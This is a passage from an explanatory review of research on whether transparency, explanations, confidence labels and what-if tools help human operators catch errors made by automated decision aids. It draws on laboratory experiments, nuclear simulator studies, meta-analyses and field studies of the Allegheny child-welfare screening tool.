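People who saw projections missed more errors, but the study was small and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). They also accepted correct advice slightly more often, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Most of the extra agreement came when the AI projected a loss. In those cases, people followed it 80.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.7 percent without projections (p = 0.08). Jakubik and colleagues called this a pilot study, and its results support the objection but don't settle it.

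Even a wrong projection gives the operator something to check against events. On the first day of doubled demand, the pharmacy's screen would have projected that the wards would use 100 units, but they used 200. A pharmacist who compared the two figures the next morning would have had six days before stock fell to 825, enough time to order by hand. If the screen had shown only "no order needed", the pharmacist would have had no projected figure to compare with actual use.

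Errors that are consistently in the same direction are especially informative. In *Comparables XAI* (2026), participants estimated house values, salaries or energy use after seeing the AI's predictions and the true values for similar cases. One participant noticed that the AI had underestimated all the similar houses and adjusted the new estimate upwards. This is only one person's account, but the same reasoning would work in the pharmacy after two or three days.

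However, this reply holds only if the pharmacist compares the figures before the rule places an order, because a second order also takes five days. It is therefore better to project tomorrow's use as well as the stock in five days, and to keep yesterday's projection on the screen next to what happened.

Some projections are never checked against an outcome. Jakubik and colleagues point out that a lender sees only the outcome of the option chosen. If the AI projects a loss and the lender refuses the loan, nobody finds out whether the borrower would have repaid. In their experiment, people accepted this kind of projection most readily. A lender could learn more by granting a few of these loans anyway, but that costs money and somebody has to approve it.

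### Letting the operator change the assumptions

A what-if tool avoids part of the problem by letting the operator supply an assumption. The pharmacist enters 200 units a day instead of accepting the average of 125, and the screen shows that the shelf will be empty 0.9 days before the delivery. The calculation is the same, but the demand estimate now comes from someone who has spoken to the wards.

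*Augmenting Decision Making via Interactive What-If Analysis* (Gathani, Hulsebos and colleagues, 2021) describes a what-if tool built for business managers. The tool ranks the factors that matter most to a target, such as the share of sales deals that close. The user can then change a factor and see the predicted effect, set a goal and see what would have to change to reach it, or limit the changes to what is practical. In one example, raising the number of marketing emails that customers open by 40 percent raised the predicted share of closed deals from 41.89 to 43.24 percent. When the tool could increase opened emails by 40 to 80 percent and also change the other factors, it found a combination with a predicted share of 90.54 percent.

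A manager should be very suspicious of that last figure. The model has learned which things occur together in past data. When the tool changes the model's inputs, it shows what the model would predict for different customers, not what would happen if the company changed its behaviour. Customers may open more emails because they already intend to buy, in which case sending more emails would achieve little. The pharmacy calculation is safer because the link between daily use and an empty shelf is simple arithmetic.

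Five employees of the company that built the tool tried it in sessions where the researchers operated it for them. They found it useful, but the study did not measure whether they made better decisions.

Software can also test what-if cases, in far greater numbers than an operator could. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model sent data on invented patients to models that predict medical risk, and built a copy of each model from the predictions. A typical run took 16 minutes. On average the copies differed from the originals by 0.126 in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), compared with 0.186 for an analyst's copies. These are errors of about two and three percentage points for a patient whose predicted risk is 20 percent.

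A hospital that cannot see a supplier's formula could still use an accurate copy to learn a good deal about what the model will do. But the copy makes the same mistakes as the original, so someone who knows medicine still has to judge whether the answers make sense.

### Nearby cases

A display can also show the smallest change that would have led to a different decision, which computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. In the pharmacy it might read "830 in stock; the rule orders at 825". Staff can then see that the decision depends on five units, and may count the shelf again. If the stock were 2,000, a small miscount would not change the decision, so they could skip the recount. Some displays give a range of values instead of a single nearby case.

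These displays are most helpful for finding decisions that depend on a doubtful fact. They are less helpful when the model's limit is wrong, as it is in the pharmacy rule on day 7. The display would correctly show that the limit is 825, but a technician would still need to know that it should be at least 1,000.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested interval-based counterfactual explanations on house prices. For each house, participants chose whether to use the AI's price or enter their own. They tended to make larger errors when they entered their own, whichever explanation they had. They may have done so mostly for the hardest houses, so this does not prove that they should have followed the AI, but it gives little sign that they knew when their own estimate would be better.

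### Evidence for and against each option

All these methods start from something the model has already produced. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that for some decisions the system should not make a recommendation. He compares two friends, Bluster and Prudence, who have equally good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you have in mind, then gives you the points for and against it and any alternative you mention. Miller argues that most decision aids behave like Bluster, even when they explain themselves, because their explanations only defend the recommendation. He calls Prudence's approach evaluative AI.

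In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The system highlights three likely ones, and the doctor picks one to explore, such as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The screen then shows that the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itching and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can check the other conditions the same way before deciding.

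In the pharmacy, a screen of this kind would show the reasons for and against ordering now, instead of the message "no order needed". The reasons for ordering would be that the wards used 1,400 units last week and that a delivery takes five days. The reasons against would be that use was half as high in the three weeks before, and perhaps that the drug expires soon. A pharmacist reading this would probably ask the right question, which is whether last week was exceptional.

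Miller supports the proposal with research on how experts decide. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one explanation of a problem did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees quickly settled on an explanation and then looked for evidence against it. Miller also reports that when he described Bluster and Prudence at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence, because people may like the idea of Prudence and still want a quick answer at work.

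He concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more effort. He recommends the method for decisions that are fairly important and infrequent, where the person has time to think and has to answer for the result. The method would suit the pharmacist with one puzzling drug but not a technician with 300 routine orders.

This approach can also pass the model's mistakes on to the doctor. If the right condition isn't among the three highlighted out of seven, the doctor may never explore it. The model that supplies the evidence may also misjudge how much a symptom matters. But the problem with the apartment prices was that people stayed close to a wrong answer, and here the doctor has no single answer to stay close to. Miller's paper presents an argument and a prototype but no experiment, so it doesn't show how much this approach would help.

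### Showing the conditions instead of the reasons

Operators can also judge what will happen by looking at the situation themselves. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared this with giving them explanations, using the same simulated Mars landings and unreliable AI as the earlier study by Srivastava and colleagues. All 180 participants looked at charts of the landing path and made a decision, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their minds. Some were first shown the weather and other conditions, some received a one-sentence explanation with the recommendation, some got both, and some got neither.

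The explanation always supported the AI's recommendation. When the AI was wrong, it cited two or three charts that were ambiguous or contradicted the recommendation, so an attentive participant could have noticed the mismatch.

People with neither aid made the right final decision about 70 percent of the time. Those with the conditions, the explanation or both were right significantly more often, about 80 percent of the time, and these three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Explanations can therefore help in some tasks. They may have helped here because people had already made up their own minds and could check the reasons against charts on the same screen.

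People who had only the explanation were slightly more likely to switch to the AI's side than people who saw the conditions. The paper reports p < 0.0001 for the effect of the aids on switching, but its test statistic, F(3, 172) = 3.47, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. The effect is still significant, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the reported p-value suggests. Srivastava and Feigh took the data for two of the four groups, those with neither aid and those with only the conditions, from their earlier experiments, so some of the differences between groups may come from the participants or the occasion.

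Showing the conditions has a practical advantage, because nobody has to explain the model. A pharmacy could show each ward's use over the last seven days next to the stock level, and the display would stay accurate even if the supplier replaced the reordering rule with a neural network.

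## Timely intervention: what controlled experiments show

An operator who times interventions well steps in when the model is wrong and holds back when it is right. Every decision to accept or reject an output has one of four results:

| | The output is correct | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The operator accepts it | Correct output accepted | Missed error |
| The operator rejects it | Needless override | Caught error |

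Operators can easily miss fewer errors by making more needless overrides, or the reverse. A nurse who accepts every output makes no needless overrides but misses every error, while one who rejects every output catches all the errors but gets no benefit from the model. Experimenters have to count missed errors and needless overrides separately, because an overall accuracy figure may not show a change in the balance between them.

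Speed also matters, since the Boeing test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS was too late. But most laboratory tasks of this kind show people one output at a time and give them a fixed number of seconds to judge it, so the tasks mainly test whether people intervene in the right cases.

### Measuring sensitivity and bias

Researchers often turn the four results into two numbers from signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. H is the share of correct advice that a person accepts, and F is the share of wrong advice they accept. The share of errors caught is then 1 − F.

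sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50 percent gives 0, 84 percent gives about 1, and 16 percent gives about −1.

Sensitivity is the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. It is zero for someone who accepts both equally often, and it rises as the gap between H and F widens. Bias is the tendency to agree or disagree regardless of whether the advice is correct. A negative c means a bias towards agreeing.

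Suppose one operator accepts 84 percent of correct advice and 16 percent of wrong advice, which gives her a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. A colleague accepts 93 percent of correct advice and 31 percent of wrong advice, which gives him a d′ of about 2 and a c of about −0.5. They are equally good at telling correct advice from wrong, but the colleague accepts advice more readily, so he makes fewer needless overrides and misses about twice as many errors.

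### Choosing between two uninhabited vehicles

A research group at the University of Western Australia has run a series of experiments that measure all four results. The clearest, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), gave 131 students 200 simulated missions each. In each mission, the student had 25 seconds to choose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for a search. The vehicles differed in travel time, fuel use and how easily other people could detect them, and the screen showed how much weight to give each factor. Map symbols marked conditions, such as rain, that changed the figures for any vehicle whose route passed through them.

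An automated aid called the Recommender proposed one of the vehicles and was right in 75 percent of missions. Students completed half the missions with low transparency, where the screen showed only how much importance the Recommender gave to each factor. In the other half, with high transparency, the screen also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor, which conditions it had taken into account, and its calculations.

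In an invented mission, travel time counts for 80 percent of the decision. Vehicle 1 needs 20 minutes and vehicle 2 needs 24, but rain on vehicle 1's route adds 8, so vehicle 2 is faster. If the Recommender leaves out the rain, it recommends vehicle 1. On the high-transparency screen, the bar for vehicle 1 shows 20 and has no rain symbol above it, so a student who compares the bar with the map can see that the rain was left out. In a tenth of the experiment's missions with correct advice, though, the Recommender made a mistake that did not change the answer, so finding a mistake was not always a reason to reject the advice.

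Among the 64 students who received no information about the Recommender's confidence, high transparency raised the acceptance of correct advice from 85 to 91 percent. The share of errors they caught barely moved, from 72 to 73 percent. (These figures come from the paper's detailed results, because its summary of averages has the two acceptance rates the wrong way round.) Since 75 of every 100 recommendations were correct, the results per 100 decisions were roughly:

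| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 64 | 68 |
| Needless overrides | 11 | 7 |
| Caught errors | 18 | 18 |
| Missed errors | 7 | 7 |

So high transparency helped students avoid intervening when the Recommender was right, but it didn't help them catch its mistakes. The same pattern appeared among the other 67 students. Each student saw 25 wrong recommendations at each level of transparency, so the experiment had a fair chance of detecting a sizeable improvement in how many errors they caught. Students also decided faster with high transparency, in 10.7 seconds instead of 11.9, and rated the work slightly less demanding.

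How much the advice helped is less certain. In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, these 64 students chose correctly 84 percent of the time. With its advice, they were right about 82 percent of the time under low transparency and about 86 or 87 percent under high transparency. The practice missions came first and weren't a proper comparison group, but the advice seems to have done little for accuracy until students could see the reasoning behind it.

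Putting the averages into the formulas gives:

low transparency: d′ = 1.04 − (−0.58) = 1.62, and c = −½(1.04 − 0.58) = −0.23

high transparency: d′ = 1.34 − (−0.61) = 1.95, and c = −½(1.34 − 0.61) = −0.36

Tatasciore and colleagues report somewhat higher sensitivities, 1.79 and 2.18, because they calculated d′ for each student before averaging. By either calculation, students became better at telling correct advice from wrong advice and also more inclined to agree with it. Their greater inclination to agree cancelled the gain in caught errors. If their sensitivity had improved but their bias had stayed the same, they would have caught about 77 percent of errors, but would also have made roughly two more needless overrides per 100 decisions.

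Whether that would have been better depends on what the mistakes cost. Some bias towards agreeing is sensible when most advice is correct. In the standard theory, the bias that keeps the total cost of mistakes lowest is:

best c = ln[(share of advice wrong × cost of a missed error) ÷ (share of advice correct × cost of a needless override)] ÷ d′

If a missed error and a needless override are equally bad, the best c with high transparency is ln(0.25 ÷ 0.75) ÷ 1.95 = −0.56. The students' actual c was −0.36, so they agreed less readily than they should have. If a missed error is three times as bad, the best c is 0 and they agreed too readily. Their c would be right if a missed error were about one and a half times as bad. With low transparency, they had behaved as though it were about twice as bad. In a job where a missed error is ten times as bad, the extra information would have moved them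 in the wrong direction.

Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may not examine the extra information closely enough to check the advice. The reason may also be simpler. Students with low transparency have to do the sums themselves, and they disagree with the Recommender whenever their answer differs, even if the mistake is theirs. High transparency shows them the correct sums when the Recommender is right, which prevents many needless overrides. When the Recommender is wrong, the sums on the screen are wrong too, and students still have to compare them with the map. This would explain why only needless overrides became rarer, but the experiment can't confirm it because it did not record where students looked.

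### Showing how confident the system is

Confidence information seems a natural way to direct people's attention to doubtful cases. In the same experiment, 67 of the students saw each recommendation labeled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these labels meant 90 and 60 percent, and the labels were accurate. Of the 25 errors in each block of 100 missions, 20 were in recommendations labeled "somewhat" confident.

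Students clearly used the labels:

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted, low transparency | 85% | 89% |
| Correct advice accepted, high transparency | 89% | 93% |
| Errors caught, low transparency | 74% | 62% |
| Errors caught, high transparency | 75% | 67% |

Yet confidence information had no significant effect on overall accuracy, speed, workload or trust. With high transparency, students who saw the confidence labels made about 6.5 needless overrides and missed about 6.7 errors per 100 decisions, while students without the labels had about 6.8 of each. The labels changed how readily students agreed with the Recommender but did not significantly change their ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, even with high transparency. Students did not use the lower confidence label as a cue to check the Recommender's sums and find the mistake.

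The overall result may depend on the experiment's design. Each label appeared on half the recommendations, so participants' extra caution with one label roughly offset their extra agreement with the other. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest testing labels that only rarely warn of low confidence.

Earlier results are mixed. In two experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, people judged whether pictures contained more blue or orange dots, and detailed confidence figures did not help them use an aid better. Confidence figures also made no significant difference in the ship-steering task of Pharmer and colleagues. But McGuirl and Sarter (2006) found that pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft showed less automation bias when they saw the aid's current confidence instead of its overall reliability. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the aids differed in how accurate they were at lower confidence.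 The pilots' aid was right only 25 percent of the time when its confidence was low, so rejecting its advice was usually correct. The Recommender was still right 60 percent of the time when it was only somewhat confident, so a student who rejected all that advice would have made more mistakes.

Alarms that show several levels of likelihood have also helped people more than simple on-off alarms. People in those studies had a second task to do at the same time, so they may have had more use for a quick indication of which alarms to investigate than students who could give each mission their full attention.

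### Getting people to check the advice

High transparency can help people catch more errors when they expect them. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024), participants learned before each block of missions how reliable the advice would be. With less reliable advice, high transparency helped them accept more of the correct recommendations and catch more of the wrong ones. With highly reliable advice, they missed more errors, and high transparency did not prevent this. This is a problem for designers because organisations try to install reliable systems, which give staff little reason to check the advice.

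*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) compared low with high transparency, and participants who received feedback about their trust with participants who didn't. When a participant's trust was inappropriate, the feedback told them to take their time and check the display. High transparency improved accuracy and speed, but the feedback did not improve accuracy, either alone or combined with high transparency.

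Another approach, similar to Miller's proposal for evaluative AI, is to give people the information without a recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 142 students in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025). One group saw no extra information. A second saw the system's final score for each vehicle on each factor, and a third also saw how the system calculated those scores. Every student did 60 missions with recommendations, which were right 82.5 percent of the time, and 60 without.

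Students chose correctly in 89 percent of missions with recommendations and 85 percent without. When they had recommendations, students with extra information did better than those without it, but the information made no significant difference when they had no recommendations. A direct test found no significant difference between the information's effects with and without recommendations (p = 0.28), so the results don't establish that information helps only alongside advice. They do count against the idea that information is more useful without a recommendation. They only partly test Miller's proposal, because the students saw one system's calculations rather than arguments for and against each vehicle.

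Students who had extra information also had to say after each mission whether it was accurate. They were right 94 percent of the time without recommendations and 93 percent with them, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). This fits the idea that a recommendation makes people check less, though the difference is only one percentage point. Even so, both figures are high, so these students could find mistakes in the display when that was part of their job. They also got feedback on their answers after every mission.

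Whether students could check the information mattered more than how much of it they saw. Students who saw the workings as well as the final scores made correct decisions faster, in 15.7 seconds instead of 19.9, and reported a lower workload. This is probably because they could compare the workings with the map one item at a time, while students who saw only a final score had to repeat the whole calculation to check it.

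Operators might also study the information more carefully if they chose when to see it. In two experiments with 73 and 88 students, Tatasciore and colleagues let the students choose between low and high transparency for each mission in one block. They chose high transparency in only 39 percent of missions in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second, although there was no penalty for doing so. Twelve students in the first experiment and 21 in the second never chose it. In the first experiment, students tended to choose it for missions they had rated difficult, but not for missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

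Letting students choose the level of transparency did not make them more accurate than giving them a fixed level. One problem with choice is that a person has to suspect a mistake before asking for the information that would reveal it, and a wrong recommendation on a mission that looks easy may never arouse suspicion.

Unlike in the group's earlier work, high transparency did not significantly improve sensitivity in these two experiments, even when it was fixed. Part of the reason may be that students need time to learn how to use a fuller display. In the second experiment, students with high transparency did no better than those with low transparency in the first block, but they did better in the third (p = 0.03). A short trial of a new screen at work could therefore underestimate its value.

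People also differ in how much they benefit from transparency. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) measured attention control, the ability to stay focused on relevant information and ignore distractions. More transparency improved accuracy for people with high attention control but not for those with low attention control. Average accuracy can therefore improve even when some operators get no benefit from the display. Other experiments by the same group found that high transparency did not offset the harm from time pressure or extra tasks, so a busy shift may cause similar difficulties for everyone.

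Tatasciore and colleagues combined six of the group's vehicle experiments and found the same pattern as before. On average, high transparency increased the acceptance of correct advice, improved sensitivity, sped up decisions and lowered workload. It also made people more inclined to agree with the advice, and it did not significantly increase the share of errors they caught. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), however, more transparency reduced sensitivity and people caught fewer errors.

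All six experiments used nearly the same task, and most of the participants were students who learned it in under an hour. They received a wrong recommendation every four to six missions and found out immediately whether they had been right. An operator whose system fails once a month gets far less practice at catching errors. The experiments are good evidence about how people respond to advice when they can check it, but they probably make catching errors look easier than it is at work.

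### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Fewer experiments have involved experienced operators, and the most relevant come from nuclear power. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies with licensed crews in full-scope simulators, which reproduce the control room and the behaviour of the whole plant.

The first two studies dealt with automation of individual components, including interlocks, controllers that keep a quantity such as pressure steady, and protections that shut equipment down. In the transparent versions, the displays showed crews what these functions were doing. The results supported the claim that transparency improves performance.

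The third study examined automation that carried out operating procedures the crew would normally perform, and separate displays showed its activity. Transparency did not bring the same benefit this time. According to Rajabiyazdi's summary, participants performed worst when they received more information about more capable automation, even though their trust came to match the automation's abilities more closely.

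The results may differ because the kinds of automation differed. A crew that sees why a valve has closed learns something about the plant it is already watching. When software carries out a procedure, the crew has to follow the software as well as the plant, and may also have to divide its work differently. Tatasciore and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the simulator studies, warning that making a whole work system transparent can change operators' roles, tasks and teamwork, with unexpected effects on performance.

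The displays could also be the explanation. Information about a component can appear next to it, but a separate display gives the crew one more place to look. The third study differed from the others in both the automation and the displays, so it can't show which mattered. The 2009 control-room experiment that Skraaning and colleagues cite as a case of overload comes from the same research programme, which makes the concern about extra displays more plausible.

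The tasks also differed from the vehicle missions in a way that affects what "timely" means. The students had to answer each recommendation they received. Nuclear crews supervise automation that acts unless they stop it, so they have to notice when a decision is needed. An experiment that requires an answer every 25 seconds doesn't test whether people would notice.

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, reports another test with professionals, in which 34 ship navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Tatasciore and colleagues count this study among those that support transparency for experts, along with work on nuclear control and supervised driving. But they also cite it as a reason for care when a decision is urgent, because reading an explanation takes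 time.

### How well the SAT model has held up

Many of these displays, including those in the vehicle experiments, follow the SAT model. In those experiments, low transparency roughly matched level 1 (goals), and high transparency added levels 2 and 3 (reasoning and projected outcomes). If SAT is a good guide to design, people should generally perform better as designers add levels.

Skraaning and colleagues examined the evidence available in 2020 and were not convinced. They distinguished verification of the SAT model, which means checking whether the displays in the experiments really follow it, from validation, which means checking whether people then perform as it predicts.

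Verification showed that researchers had interpreted the levels differently, even within the laboratory that developed the model. Some displays put information from one level into another, or showed the same information at more than one level. A result from one "level 2" display may therefore be weak evidence about another.

On validation, the results for performance and trust were the most favourable, but they were inconsistent. Performance did not always improve from one SAT level to the next, and trust sometimes increased only in certain parts of an experiment. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and the few studies that measured situation awareness found small effects or none. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted experiments to include a basic display without SAT information, because comparing two SAT levels can't show whether either is better than having no SAT information. They concluded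 that it was too early to accept SAT as verified or validated.

The later vehicle experiments partly answer this criticism. They use similar displays each time and find an average gain in sensitivity, but most add levels 2 and 3 together, so they cannot separate the value of reasoning from the value of projections. Gegoff and colleagues came closer to separating them in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, where one group had a display based on level 2 and another had level 3 as well. When students received recommendations, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.16), although the group with level 3 decided faster. The study also included a group with no extra information, the kind of comparison Skraaning and colleagues asked for.

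SAT also assumes that people perform better when they understand the situation better. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies from many kinds of work, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance. This gives the assumption some support, but it does not show that a transparent display improves understanding, or that an operator who understands the situation will override a wrong output.

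### Why the reviews disagree

A reader who looks for a summary of this research can find one to support almost any position. The three largest reviews reach different conclusions:

- Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) drew on 81 studies and found that transparency generally improves how accurately people use automation.
- van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, examined 17 studies and found an overall positive trend, with exceptions.
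- Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten comparable studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

Part of the disagreement comes from which studies the reviewers included. Van de Merwe and colleagues narrowed 1,714 search results to 17 peer-reviewed experiments that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work, about half of them military. They also describe two earlier reviews, each covering five experiments, two of which appeared in both. One reported emerging evidence that people use transparent automation more accurately, while the other described the evidence as incomplete or inconclusive. With so few studies in each review, the three that differ can change the conclusion.

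Reviewers also used different methods. Van de Merwe and colleagues recorded whether each study found an improvement, no effect or a decline, and looked for a pattern. This works even when studies measure different things, but it gives a small study as much influence as a large one and doesn't estimate the size of the benefit. If journals are less likely to publish experiments that found no effect, a count of published results will also look too favourable.

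Rajabiyazdi found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, and asked which were similar enough to combine. Researchers had used "transparency" for many kinds of information, and the transparent display in one experiment could resemble the basic display in another. Rajabiyazdi therefore sorted the comparisons by whether the display added one, two or more types of information.

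To combine the studies, Rajabiyazdi converted each result into Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. Rajabiyazdi then took a weighted average using a random-effects model, which allows the true effect of transparency to differ from study to study. Because there were only ten studies and their results varied a lot, the average was uncertain, and the data did not rule out an average effect of zero.

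This does not show that transparency has no effect. The ten studies were too few to reveal much about when it helps. Sorting them by the skill participants needed, for example, left eight in one group and one in each of the others. Rajabiyazdi had also not yet assessed the studies' quality or checked whether unpublished results were missing. The review by Sargent and colleagues is larger, with 81 studies, but Rajabiyazdi notes that it does not specify the basis on which it compared them. Its average could therefore be precise and still combine results that aren't comparable.

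The reviews also use broad measures such as "performance" and "accuracy", which can improve while people catch fewer errors. Take an invented system that is right 90 percent of the time. A new display raises the acceptance of correct outputs from 85 to 91 percent but lowers the share of errors caught from 72 to 60 percent:

before: 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.72 = 83.7 percent of decisions correct

after: 0.90 × 0.91 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 87.9 percent of decisions correct

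Accuracy has risen by about four percentage points, while missed errors have risen from 2.8 to 4 per 100 decisions. A reviewer who recorded only accuracy would count this experiment in favour of the display. That would be fair for a system that sorts routine mail, but for one that warns of sepsis, the extra missed errors might outweigh all the needless overrides the display prevented. The more reliable the system is, the more accuracy depends on operators accepting its correct outputs, and the less it depends on them catching its errors.

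An average effect is also a poor forecast for a single new system. Rajabiyazdi recommends forecasting with the prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new but comparable setting is likely to fall. If the average d were 0.3 and the true effects in different systems had a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.9. Transparency would then improve performance in most systems but worsen it in roughly one in six.

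## Intervention at work: what staff do with real systems

Participants in the laboratory experiments mostly judged one recommendation at a time, and little depended on the result. Staff answer to a supervisor, have other tasks waiting, and often know things about a case that the model can't take into account. Field studies show how they behave under those conditions. But researchers can rarely give an explanation to only half of an office, so these studies are better evidence of when staff intervene than of whether transparency is the cause.

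### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call screener talks to the caller, looks up the family in the county's records and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Since August 2016, both have also had a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that draws on public records such as earlier reports and criminal history.

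For each child in a report, the tool estimates the chance that the county will later place the child outside the home and the chance that somebody will report the family again. It converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20, and the screen shows the highest score any child received. If a placement score is 18 or more, the screen also labels the investigation mandatory. The label is misleading because staff can still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

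After the launch, a fault in the database queries set some inputs to zero, so the model scored some families with a record as if they had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what staff did. Their data run to December 2017 and cover 11,802 reports in which staff had a choice, excluding families already under investigation and calls the law requires the county to investigate, such as those about sexual abuse.

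| What the screen showed | Was it right? | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Too low | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Correct or too high | about 30% |
| "Mandatory" label | All cases with the label | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Cases where the label was wrong | 57% |

If staff had simply followed the screen, the first two percentages would be about the same, and so would the last two. Staff did better with scores that were too low than with scores that were too high, perhaps because when the fault left part of a family's history out of the calculation, screeners could still read it in the records. When a score was inflated, there was no omitted history for them to find.

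The results of the investigations are some evidence that these were good decisions. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, caseworkers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

But staff may not have noticed any errors. A screener who paid little attention to the score and decided from the call and the records would produce similar figures, because a family's real history affects both her decision and the recalculated score. Consistent with this, staff investigated roughly the same share of cases that should have had the mandatory label whatever the screen showed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. But they didn't ignore the tool altogether. They investigated 58 percent of such cases before the tool was introduced and 71 percent afterwards, while the share of all reports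 they investigated stayed at about 45 percent.

The screen showed a score without reasons, so screeners did anything they got right without an explanation of the model. They could open the original records, and they had experience of making these decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not tell whether an explanation would have helped. A list of inputs might have exposed those wrongly recorded as zero, or screeners might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

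People who can see the evidence for themselves can still be misled by an automated system. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. A radiologist looks at the same image as the AI, whereas a screener has spoken to the caller and has information that the model lacks.

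Besides correcting for the fault, staff at the same office reduced the racial disparities in the tool's scores, whether or not they intended to, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by the university research group GroupLens. One worker, for instance, considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant.

### What the screeners knew about the tool

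For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues visited the hotline when the tool was about five years old. They interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors and watched most of them at work, over about 37 hours in all.

Most of these people knew very little about how the tool worked or what data it used, and one screener asked the interviewer about this. The county had published technical documents about the tool on the web but deliberately told its own staff little. The tool's designers and administrators feared that screeners who understood it would enter data to get the score they wanted. The training that staff remembered covered how to run the tool and view the score.

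So the staff studied the tool themselves. They made informal bets on what score a family would get, and they discussed surprising scores across the open office. Some ran the tool twice, with and without a particular relative, to see how much that person's records mattered. This was a home-made what-if tool, and it taught them a good deal. They correctly believed, for example, that repeated reports and younger children raise the score. Other beliefs were wrong or out of date:

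| What some staff believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| More people in a report means a higher score. | More parents or alleged perpetrators raised it, but more children lowered it. |
| Receiving welfare benefits raises the score. | The model had stopped using welfare records by November 2018. |
| The allegation makes no difference. | The model had used broad types of allegation since 2018. |

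One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then reran a case with new allegations and saw it go up. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Experiences like these led some staff to consider the tool unreliable.

Staff used their beliefs about the model to decide when to override it. For instance, separated parents fighting over custody may report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the score. A screener who has spoken to the family may know about the quarrel. But unless she also knows that repeated reports raise the score, she can't tell whether the quarrel explains the high number or the score reflects something she missed. Knowing the model's structure is useful in such cases because it helps her judge how her own information should change her reading of the score.

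Secrecy didn't fully prevent staff from adjusting the data either. One participant, who believed that the type of allegation affected the score, was reluctant to enter allegations that might raise it unfairly.

Staff were also unsure how to use a correct score. The tool predicts events over two years, while screeners mainly want to know whether a child is safe now. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), which draws on the same visits, reports that screeners didn't know how to combine the two. It also reports, as several screeners believed, that the lack of opportunities to learn about the tool limited how well they could judge when to rely on it. This is plausible, but it can't be established from 13 interviews without a better-informed group for comparison.

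Kawakami and colleagues note that caseworkers don't see the score, which makes the earlier results more convincing, because a caseworker who opened a case was not simply agreeing with the tool. But their study also raises doubt about whether those results would still hold. De-Arteaga and colleagues had wondered whether people hired after the tool arrived would be as good at correcting it. By the time Kawakami and colleagues visited, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool, and staff believed they disagreed with it less than they once had.

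### A readable rule that staff overrode

Allegheny's screeners wanted to see how their model worked, but at a fashion company, staff who could see this made worse decisions with their model. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) combines a field experiment at the company with 31 interviews of 14 employees. Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management.

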